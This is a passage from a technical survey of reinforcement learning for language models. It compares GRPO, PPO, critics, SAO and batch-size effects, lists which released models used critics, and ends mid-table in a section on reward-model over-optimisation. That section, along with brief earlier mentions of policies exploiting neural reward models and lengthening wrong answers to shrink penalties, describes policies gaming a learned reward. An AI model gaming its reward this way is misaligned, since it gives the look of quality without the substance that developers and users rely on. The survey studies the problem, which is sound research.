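When rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO gives only modestly more weight than Dr. GRPO to very easy and very hard prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a simulation with 6,000 prompts, groups of eight answers and a separate one-parameter policy for each prompt. Prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 accounted for 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO.

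Scores from a reward model are harder to handle because they can differ by tiny amounts. If four answers score 2.00, 2.01, 2.01 and 2.02, the standard deviation is about 0.007, and GRPO gives the first and last answers advantages of −1.41 and +1.41. A difference of 0.02, which may mean nothing, then has more effect than the difference between right and wrong in the example above.

GRPO also divides by length, because it averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000, so the policy can reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer. For correct answers, the same division favours short ones. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead.

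Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. Many researchers had taken growing answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason, but this experiment suggests that part of the growth came from GRPO's formula. A critic doesn't prevent this fault. All five open-source PPO programs that Liu and colleagues inspected also divided by length, although PPO's published objective doesn't.

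### Why teams dropped the critic

A critic is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes in explaining its choice of GRPO. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, the critic and its optimiser take up 112 gigabytes of GPU memory, or 16 bytes per parameter. Comparing several answers instead saves this memory and avoids having to pretrain a critic or choose its learning rate and λ.

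The saving is greatest when a program checks the answers. Liu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is then unnecessary, because its purpose is to keep the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate. Without the penalty, training needs no reference model, so only the policy remains of PPO's four networks. Training against a learned reward still requires the reward model, and usually the reference model too.

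Critics have often been inaccurate. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested the critic's predictions. They estimated the true value at each step of a solution from 256 continuations, and counted a prediction as correct if it came within 0.05 of that estimate. The critic's accuracy started low and climbed to 65%. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of the training run, it did little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

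The same critics had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which would normally indicate good training. But a critic can do well on that measure by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it rank two steps in the same solution.

VinePPO replaces the critic with branching. At each step of a solution, the policy writes nine new continuations from the text so far, and the program averages their rewards. The advantage of a step is the average after it minus the average before it. If three of nine continuations succeed when started before a step and six of nine succeed when started after it, every token in the step gets an advantage of +0.33. The policy does not train on these extra continuations.

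Branching estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. An estimate from nine samples can never come that close to a true value of 0.5, so most of the true values must have been near 0 or 1. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and GSM8K. With a 7-billion-parameter model, each training step took up to twice as long as PPO's, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, each step took up to five times as long, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about one third of the time.

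VinePPO kept PPO's settings and changed only the value estimates, so its gain over PPO is good evidence that accurate credit for individual steps helps. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that GRPO could match PPO without crediting individual steps because PPO's critics did this so poorly. However, VinePPO's branching doesn't scale well to long answers. Doubling the number of steps in a solution doubles the number of branching points and makes the average continuation about twice as long, so the amount of extra text roughly quadruples.

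### Waiting for the slowest answer

GRPO can't compute an advantage until every answer in the group is finished. This matters little when answers are short. But some attempts by a software agent end within a few commands and others run for hundreds, so finished attempts may wait a long time for the last one. In asynchronous training, the policy keeps updating during this wait, so the finished attempts go out of date.

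Some settings also allow only one attempt. A customer who reacts to an agent's answer won't repeat the conversation so that the training program can compare several answers.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for these conditions. SAO, published in July 2026 and since used in training the open model GLM-5.2, takes one rollout per prompt and trains on it as soon as it finishes. With no group to supply a baseline, it depends on its critic, and most of the design is about training that critic well:

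- The critic trains in advance on a large body of rollouts, then makes two updates for every update of the policy.
- Its attention layers stay frozen, because they had produced very large gradients in early trials.
- The advantage calculation skips text that came from tools. It links the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next, so the critic never has to predict what a tool will return.

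SAO also clips differently from PPO. It records each token's probability when the policy generates it and later compares this with the current probability. If the ratio is outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs), SAO leaves the token out of the update. PPO would keep such a token if its probability had moved in the wrong direction.

The main agent test was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software. Qwen3-30B-A3B started at 23.0%. It reached 27.0% with an improved GRPO that used SAO's clipping rule, and 29.8% with SAO. SAO's lead amounts to 14 of the 500 tasks, and chance could account for much of that. SAO also led the improved GRPO by 3.8 to 4.3 points on four sets of mathematics problems where the model could run Python, which makes a real advantage more likely.

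Two of those sets, AIME 2025 and the harder BeyondAIME, show what the parts of the design contribute:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| All of the critic's layers train | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| VAPO, without SAO's clipping | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Average of the prompt's last eight rewards, no critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |
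| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5% | 70.8% |

Without the new clipping rule, training collapsed after about 90 steps with VAPO and about 160 with GRPO, so asynchronous training needed a rule of this kind whether or not it used a critic.

The comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the critic. Both methods used 128 rollouts per update, but SAO's came from 128 prompts and GRPO's from 16. The greater variety of prompts might have helped by itself, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the version with no critic also took one rollout per prompt and barely improved on the starting model.

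Hou and colleagues also simulated a setting with one attempt per prompt and changing preferences. A language model judged short pieces of writing and rewarded good ones in the currently favoured style, which changed twice during training. SAO recovered from each change faster than a version that used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline. After a change, that average still contains rewards from the old style.

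*Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reproduced SAO without its pretrained critic, which is not public, by starting the critic as a copy of the policy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 500 steps and tested it on three years of AIME problems. When the model had to write its solution in one turn, the reproduction averaged 61.9%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO. When it could run Python along the way, the reproduction averaged 63.2% and GRPO 61.8%. These gaps are small, but they fit the idea that a critic is more useful when a rollout consists of many separate decisions.

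The reproduction started slowly in both settings. After 100 steps it trailed GRPO by 9.9 points on the one-turn problems and by 6.0 with Python. Bai and colleagues blame the untrained critic. Its explained variance was about −3 and −5 when the policy began to train, and did not reach zero until about step 30 in one setting and step 36 in the other. This explanation fits the Python runs better than the one-turn runs, where the policy's training accuracy fell behind only after about step 50, when the critic had already recovered. Bai and colleagues suggest that a critic adds little on one-turn solutions because the group average is already a good baseline.

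Their remedy, Li²SAO, begins with groups of eight answers. The policy trains on GRPO's advantages, and the critic learns to predict how far each answer's reward will be from the group's average. Recognising an easy prompt doesn't help, so the critic has to learn what separates good answers from bad ones. Once it ranks correct answers above wrong ones reliably enough, training switches permanently to single rollouts. Li²SAO reached 67.0% on the one-turn problems and 64.6% with Python, better than either method alone. All of these results come from one family of small models and one training dataset.

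### Direction and noise

Most comparisons between PPO and GRPO use a single batch size, and the choice varies between studies. VAPO used 512 rollouts per update and SAO used 128. Wei, Pu and colleagues argue in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (November 2026) that the better method depends on batch size. Their study covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Every run used the same policy update rule, to isolate the effect of how advantages are estimated.

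A larger batch reduces the gradient's noise but not its bias. GRPO's gradient is noisy because a single reward scores an entire long rollout. PPO's gradient is usually less noisy, but when λ is below 1 the critic's errors bias it. Common optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore the gradient's size, so Wei and colleagues consider only its direction and describe each method with two numbers.

The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true gradient, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The noise scale v is the variance of the gradient from one rollout, divided by the squared length of the average gradient, so in a batch of v rollouts the noise is as large as the average gradient.

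For a batch of B rollouts, the expected cosine between the batch's gradient and the true gradient is approximately

c / √(1 + v/B)

If the method's average gradient is μ, with length |μ|, then the part of the batch's gradient along the true direction has an average length of c|μ|, because the noise averages to zero. The noise still adds to the gradient's total length, so the average squared length is |μ|²(1 + v/B). Dividing the first quantity by the square root of the second gives the formula. The result is approximate because the average of a ratio is not exactly the ratio of the averages.

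When B is much smaller than v, the cosine is about c√(B/v), and a method with little noise does best. When B is much larger, the cosine approaches c and more rollouts hardly help. If PPO has the lower alignment but leads at small batch sizes, GRPO overtakes it at

B\* = (c_P² v_G − c_G² v_P) / (c_G² − c_P²)

where P stands for PPO and G for GRPO. Suppose PPO has c = 0.6 and v = 100, and GRPO has c = 0.9 and v = 1,000 (invented values). Then B\* is (360 − 81)/0.45, or 620.

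| Rollouts per update | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 620 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Relying less on the critic's predictions would make PPO's gradient noisier but better aligned. With c = 0.8 and v = 300, the crossover would move from 620 to about 2,300. If instead the task became harder and both methods' original noise scales rose tenfold, the crossover would move from 620 to 6,200.

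GRPO's alignment is below 1 in this example because dividing by the standard deviation changes the prompts' weights. Dr. GRPO's average gradient points in exactly the same direction as the true gradient.

Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks: Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and HalfCheetah, where it makes a jointed figure run. The policies were small enough for the researchers to estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. They measured c and v at one large batch size and used these values to predict the cosine at smaller ones. The median error was 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah.

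The HalfCheetah measurements also showed the expected trade-off. After the first 500 updates, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, but its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. Noise grew with episode length. When episodes went from 5 actions to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum.

Training results followed the same pattern. PPO relied more on the critic when α, the constant in the length-adaptive rule for λ, was smaller. With α = 0.1 in Pendulum, GRPO overtook PPO at 4 rollouts per update for episodes of 5 actions, at 256 for 25 actions and at 65,536 for 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO with a larger α still led at 65,536 rollouts. Setting λ to 1, which left the critic only as a baseline, gave almost the same scores as α = 1.5, so a critic can be useful without bootstrapping.

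### Mathematics problems and terminal agents

The language-model runs covered one short task and one long one. In the short task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved mathematics problems in a single answer of up to 4,096 tokens. In the long task, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model completed jobs in a computer terminal using up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, and hidden tests checked the result. The critics were pretrained and had access to privileged information, such as reference solutions or the hidden tests. The table gives test scores in per cent, averaged over five benchmarks for mathematics and two for terminal jobs.

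| Task | Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
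| | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

On mathematics tasks, the best PPO version led by 2.7 points with 4 rollouts per update and by 1.9 with 16. With 1,024 or more rollouts, GRPO matched the two PPO versions that relied lightly on the critic and beat the one that relied on it heavily, which had gained very little beyond 64 rollouts, as expected from the formula for a method with poor alignment. On terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and the three methods tied at 2,048.

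A critic has to save at least as much computation as it uses. In the terminal task, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. The estimate leaves out the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and was done once for all the PPO runs. Even with all 50 hours added to this one run, PPO's total would be less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 rollouts per update, however, GRPO matched PPO's scores with 18% to 29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 rollouts per update had the highest average score of any run and needed less computation than any run with a larger batch.

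Generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal task, and agents also need resources besides GPUs, such as machines to run their commands. The more resources each rollout takes, the more important it is to learn as much as possible from it. Wei and colleagues see this as the main argument for critics in long tasks.

The terminal results are less certain than the mathematics results, partly because each terminal score comes from one training run and each mathematics score averages three. The terminal critics also saw the hidden tests, and a critic without access to them might do worse. Wei and colleagues compared critics with and without privileged information only in mathematics, where this information made a difference of at most 0.9 points on validation problems.

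Every run within a task also had the same number of updates, so runs with small batches saw far less data. We can't tell from the experiments whether those runs would have caught up with longer training. Wei and colleagues used only one starting model per task and did not vary the size of the critic. They tested their account of alignment and noise only on the control tasks, where each update used fresh rollouts and a fixed step size. Language-model training meets neither condition exactly, so the formula helps explain why the methods' performance curves cross, but developers can't yet use it to calculate the right batch size for a new model.

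None of the language-model runs in this study used a learned reward model. Ordinary RLHF resembles the mathematics task more than the terminal task, since the policy writes one fairly short answer and gets one score. This suggests that a team that can run a thousand rollouts per update would gain little from a critic in ordinary RLHF. The earlier test with written grading criteria, in which the method without a critic eventually caught up, also supports this conclusion.

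## Which released models are known to have been trained with a critic?

Developers discard the critic after training and release only the policy, so evidence that a model was trained with one must come from what its developers write about the training. The best-documented assistants of 2022 and 2023 were trained with critics. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI then trained leading open models without them, while ByteDance kept the critic for its Seed models and Z.ai adopted one for GLM-5.2.

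Some reports name PPO without describing its critic. PPO normally has one, so the table later in this section marks these cases as "implied".

### The early assistants

InstructGPT was trained with a critic that started as a copy of its reward model. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it described the same procedure and again named PPO as the algorithm.

Anthropic also used PPO to train its 2022 assistant models, which had up to 52 billion parameters and are described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). The reward was a learned reward model's score minus a KL penalty with β = 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a difference of 0.1 changes the predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%. The team thought the penalty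 might be unnecessary. Roughly every week, they collected new comparisons on their latest models and retrained both the reward model and the policy.

DeepMind's Sparrow, a research system from September 2022, used A2C instead of PPO. Glaese and colleagues trained one reward model on people's preferences between answers and another to predict whether an answer broke one of 23 rules, such as a ban on pretending to be human. To train the second model, they asked people to try to make Sparrow break a particular rule. A program added rewards for short answers and correct formatting, but most of the total reward was learned.

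Meta's Llama 2 (July 2023) also had two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Touvron and colleagues used the safety score if the prompt was on a list of risky ones or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. For example, an answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety was rewarded only on its safety score. For most of the process, the team used rejection sampling, in which the policy writes several answers and is then trained to imitate the one with the highest reward. They added PPO only at the end, so Llama 2's quality is weak evidence for the value of a critic. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta replaced PPO with DPO, which has no critic.

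### Reasoning models without a critic

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, reconstructs the model's development from the first version of DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, applying GRPO directly to a base model that had not been trained to imitate good answers. The reward came from simple rules that checked the answer and its format. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models because it had found that the policy might exploit them in large-scale training.

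DeepSeek had also abandoned two ways of judging unfinished answers. One was a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. The other was a tree search guided towards promising partial answers by a value model, which has much the same task as a critic. The value model was hard to train, so the policy couldn't keep improving through search.

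DeepSeek trained the final R1 with rule-based rewards on reasoning problems and learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on general prompts. According to a later version of the report, published in *Nature* in September 2025, the final stage of reinforcement learning used the learned preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. That version also compares GRPO with PPO on mathematics problems, using a smaller model. PPO did much worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1, which is consistent with the final reward fading over long answers when λ is below 1.

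Other developers also chose GRPO, which does not use a critic. Tülu 3 was trained using PPO with a critic in 2024, but Tülu 3.1 switched to GRPO in February 2025. Alibaba used GRPO to train Qwen3's reasoning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, and later added learned rewards for general tasks.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, used a different method without a value model. *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on a model for agents, combines verifiable rewards with the model's own assessments of its answers. For each prompt, the policy from the previous step writes K answers, and training minimises the average of

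( Rᵢ − R̄ − τ log( π(yᵢ | x) / π_old(yᵢ | x) ) )²

where R̄ is the group's average reward and τ is a constant that limits how far the policy moves. If an answer earns 1 in a group that averages 0.5, and τ is 1 (an invented value), the error is zero once the answer's probability has risen by a factor of e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65. The formula comes from the solution for the optimal policy π\* given earlier, with the previous policy as the reference model and the group average in place of β log Z.

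Moonshot uses the word "critic" for what this report calls a reward model. According to *Kimi K2*, aakashkumarnain's notes on Moonshot's report, the "K2 critic" compares pairs of finished answers against written criteria, called rubrics. It keeps training during reinforcement learning, using rollouts on problems that a program can check.

### How DeepSeek-V4 learns from specialists

DeepSeek still used GRPO in 2026, but no longer to train the final model directly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes first training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, each on examples and then with GRPO. DeepSeek also trained versions for three levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties and context limits.

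The reward was again mixed, with programs scoring the tasks that were easy to check. For the rest, DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a single number and had the actor itself assess answers against rubrics, reasoning in text before giving a judgement. Reinforcement learning trained the same network both to answer and to judge, so every update to the policy can also change how its answers are judged. In InstructGPT, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained. DeepSeek says its approach made scoring robust and required few human labels, but its description of the method includes no measured comparison to support this.

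More than ten specialists then served as teachers for one final model, in a process called on-policy distillation. The final model, or student, writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the teachers. The loss is

L = Σ wᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

where πᵢ is teacher i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose the student gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 nats. Earlier methods often estimated this from the sampled token alone, which would give −0.41 for the first token and +1.39 for the second. Those estimates average 0.31 but are very noisy. DeepSeek instead computed the sum over the entire vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, and reports steadier training.

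This distillation stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage DeepSeek used for V3.2. It doesn't need a critic because the teachers provide feedback at every token and there is no final reward to predict. The rewards used to train the specialists still influence the final model through the probabilities it copies from them.

Moonshot may have trained its 2.8-trillion-parameter model of July 2026 in a similar way. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and programming tasks but doesn't name an algorithm. Tim Rots's independent reimplementation of *Kimi K3* includes a generative reward model and distillation from nine experts. The reimplementation is only indirect evidence of how Moonshot trained the model, and it doesn't show whether the experts had critics.

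### Seed and GLM

ByteDance's Seed team kept the critic while many others were dropping it. Its April 2025 report on Seed1.5-Thinking, a model with 200 billion parameters (20 billion active per token), lists the same main fixes for the critic as VAPO. Rewards came from verifiers for problems with a known answer and from a learned model that compared pairs of answers for open-ended requests. In May 2025 the team reported using a variant of PPO for Seed1.5-VL, a model that also takes images, with a single critic predicting both the learned and the verifiable rewards.

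*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai made the opposite change from the Tülu team, using GRPO for earlier GLM models and switching to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2. According to the article, the tasks ran so long that Z.ai split each attempt into pieces, which made it hard to compare an attempt with the group average. Hou and colleagues, two of whom worked on the method as interns at Z.ai, instead cite the delay while a group waits for its slowest attempt. The two explanations are compatible, since both problems come from long and uneven rollouts.

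Hou and colleagues state that their single-rollout method, SAO, was used in reinforcement learning for agents on GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters and uses 40 billion for each token. GLM-5.2 therefore had a critic during at least that part of its training. They don't show how much the critic helped it, because all their published comparisons used the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They caution that the findings might not carry over to smaller models or ordinary RLHF.

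One of those comparisons is between SAO's critic, which predicts a value at every token, and critics that predict one value for each turn. A turn is everything the agent writes between two tool responses, and the turn-level versions give every token in it the same advantage. After 400 training steps, the token-level version scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 and 66.8% on BeyondAIME. The better of two turn-level versions scored 87.3% and 62.8%, so treating each turn as one action lost some useful information.

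Z.ai kept SAO for GLM-5.3 in August 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A grader agent scored the model's work. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution, then tested it on a correct solution and on an untouched or unfinished one. Z.ai used the grader's scores only if it accepted the correct solution and rejected the other.

The official model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, because the two models share the same base. The score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 46.2 to 66.9. Both models used SAO, so this gain isn't evidence that critics work better than group averages. The main reported change was a larger and more varied set of training tasks.

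| Model | Date | Source of reward | Algorithm | Critic | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Early 2022 | Learned | PPO | Yes | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Anthropic's assistant | April 2022 | Learned | PPO | Implied | Yuntao Bai and colleagues |
| Sparrow | September 2022 | Mixed, mostly learned | A2C | Yes | Glaese and colleagues |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Learned | Rejection sampling, then PPO | Implied | Touvron and colleagues |
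| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Program, in the final stage | PPO | Yes | *Tulu 3* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Mixed | GRPO | None | DeepSeek's report |
| Seed1.5-Thinking | April 2025 | Mixed | PPO with VAPO's repairs | Yes | ByteDance's report |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | Mixed | GRPO for reasoning | None for reasoning | Alibaba's report |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Mixed | Squared error with a group average | None | *Kimi K2* |
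| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | Mixed | GRPO, then distillation | None | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| GLM-5.2 | 2026 | Not specified in the SAO paper | SAO for agents | Yes | Hou and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Includes grader agents | SAO | Yes | *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |

### What can be inferred about closed models

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. In its technical report of March 2023, it confirmed that it had used RLHF but explicitly withheld details of the training method, citing competition and safety. It did describe part of the reward, which came from GPT-4 classifiers that checked, for example, whether the policy had refused a harmful request. Even when a model's weights are public, it may be unclear whether the model was trained with a critic. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and described their reinforcement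 learning as similar to that of its closed model o3.

A report can also describe the feedback used in training without showing whether there was a critic. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) lists human feedback, training in selected character traits and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Such feedback can supply the reward for training with or without a critic. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a "critic" alongside a reward model, but defines it as a prompted model that grades answers against rubrics, so it is a judge like Moonshot's.

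These documents describe older models and don't show whether the strongest closed models of late 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had critics. Papers by a company's staff are an unreliable guide unless they name the model that used the method, as Hou and colleagues do. In March and April 2025, ByteDance researchers published both DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a critic, and VAPO, which depends on one. Someone who had read only the DAPO paper might have wrongly guessed that Seed1.5-Thinking was trained without a critic.

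The open models don't settle whether closed developers use critics, either. Z.ai adopted a critic because it was training agents on long tasks, and closed developers do this too. But they may have enough compute for thousands of rollouts per update, and in Wei and colleagues' terminal experiments the critic's lead had disappeared by 2,048 rollouts. DeepSeek-V4 also raises the possibility that a developer trains specialists with different algorithms and then distils them into one model, so the final model might have learned from teachers trained both with and without critics.

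## What happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model?

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's answers get worse while the reward model's score keeps rising. Measuring it with human judges is expensive, because estimating the policy's quality at every stage of training takes many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a second reward model in place of people. Most later work on over-optimisation builds on that experiment.

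### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in, or gold model, was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It compared pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of its 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy's score and tracked the gold score, which played no part in the optimisation. They set the gold scale so that the starting policy averaged 0 and one unit was one standard deviation.

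They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, and its KL divergence from the original policy follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

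One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a rambling answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts were erratic, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves.

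### The two curves

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold reward R was close to

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to each set of runs, and β is not the weight of the KL penalty. The slope of the second formula is α − β − β log d. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, it reaches zero when log d = 1, so the peak is at d ≈ 2.72.

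| d | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

At a KL of 54.6 the policy is no better than when it started, although its proxy score may be the highest it has been. Under this formula, the gain falls back to zero at e², or about 7.4, times the KL of the peak, whatever the constants, so a developer who overshoots the peak a little loses little. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

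For best-of-n, the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL at which it peaks. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt, and disappears at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n can over-optimise, but the number of answers required usually stops it from going very far.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula as strictly, because they chose it after seeing the full curves. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

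### What moves the peak

A policy can be optimised further against a larger reward model before its gold reward starts to fall. In the PPO runs, a single value of α fitted the results for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example would move the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.1 and raise the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

More comparisons also help, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a substantially better score.

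The size of the policy made little difference to over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy evidently did not exploit the reward model's errors any sooner. This comparison covers only two policies, both far weaker than current models.

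The formula also predicts what would happen if a developer retrained the reward model as the policy moved. Suppose k successive reward models each guide the policy over a distance of d/k, the constants stay the same, and the distances add up. The total gold reward is then

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example, using four reward models instead of one would raise the gold reward at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail when k is large.

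### KL as a penalty and as a measure

Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty. Runs with a penalty followed the same curve of gold reward against KL distance as runs without one, but the policy stopped moving sooner, so the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. It did raise the proxy score at any given KL, but this only widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on PPO's other settings. If it holds more generally, a penalty can still prevent a decline in gold reward, but the developer has to know how far the policy can move before the decline begins.

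KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did, both for the same gain in gold reward and before over-optimising. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO's gold reward peaked somewhat higher.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the largest gain that any method could achieve at a given KL. The calculation starts from the optimal policy π\* derived earlier, for which log(π\*/π₀) = R/β − log Z, where β is now the penalty's weight. Averaging this equation over answers from π\*, averaging it again over answers from π₀, and subtracting the second result from the first gives

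E\*[R] − E₀[R] = β [ KL(π\* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π\*) ]

If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the limit on the gain is σ√(2 KL), which is proportional to d. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-n came close to this limit at every KL. The best PPO, GRPO and DPO runs fell well short of it, which means that much of their movement away from the reference model did not increase the reward. At the highest KL, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt, which is impractical in a product.

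### Why the gold reward falls

The usual name for the problem is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control.

The simplest explanation is noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z, and both follow normal distributions. If an answer has a proxy score of x̂, its expected gold reward is

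E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With variances of 1 and 0.5, the fraction is two thirds, so raising the proxy score by 3 points raises the gold reward by 2. The other point of the increase comes from selecting answers that the reward model happened to overrate. The fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise slows the growth of the gold reward but never makes it fall. The measured gold reward curves do fall, so the reward model must also make another kind of error.

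*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail. Gao and colleagues illustrate two of them with answer length, which can also illustrate the other two.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains noise | Some long answers score well by luck |
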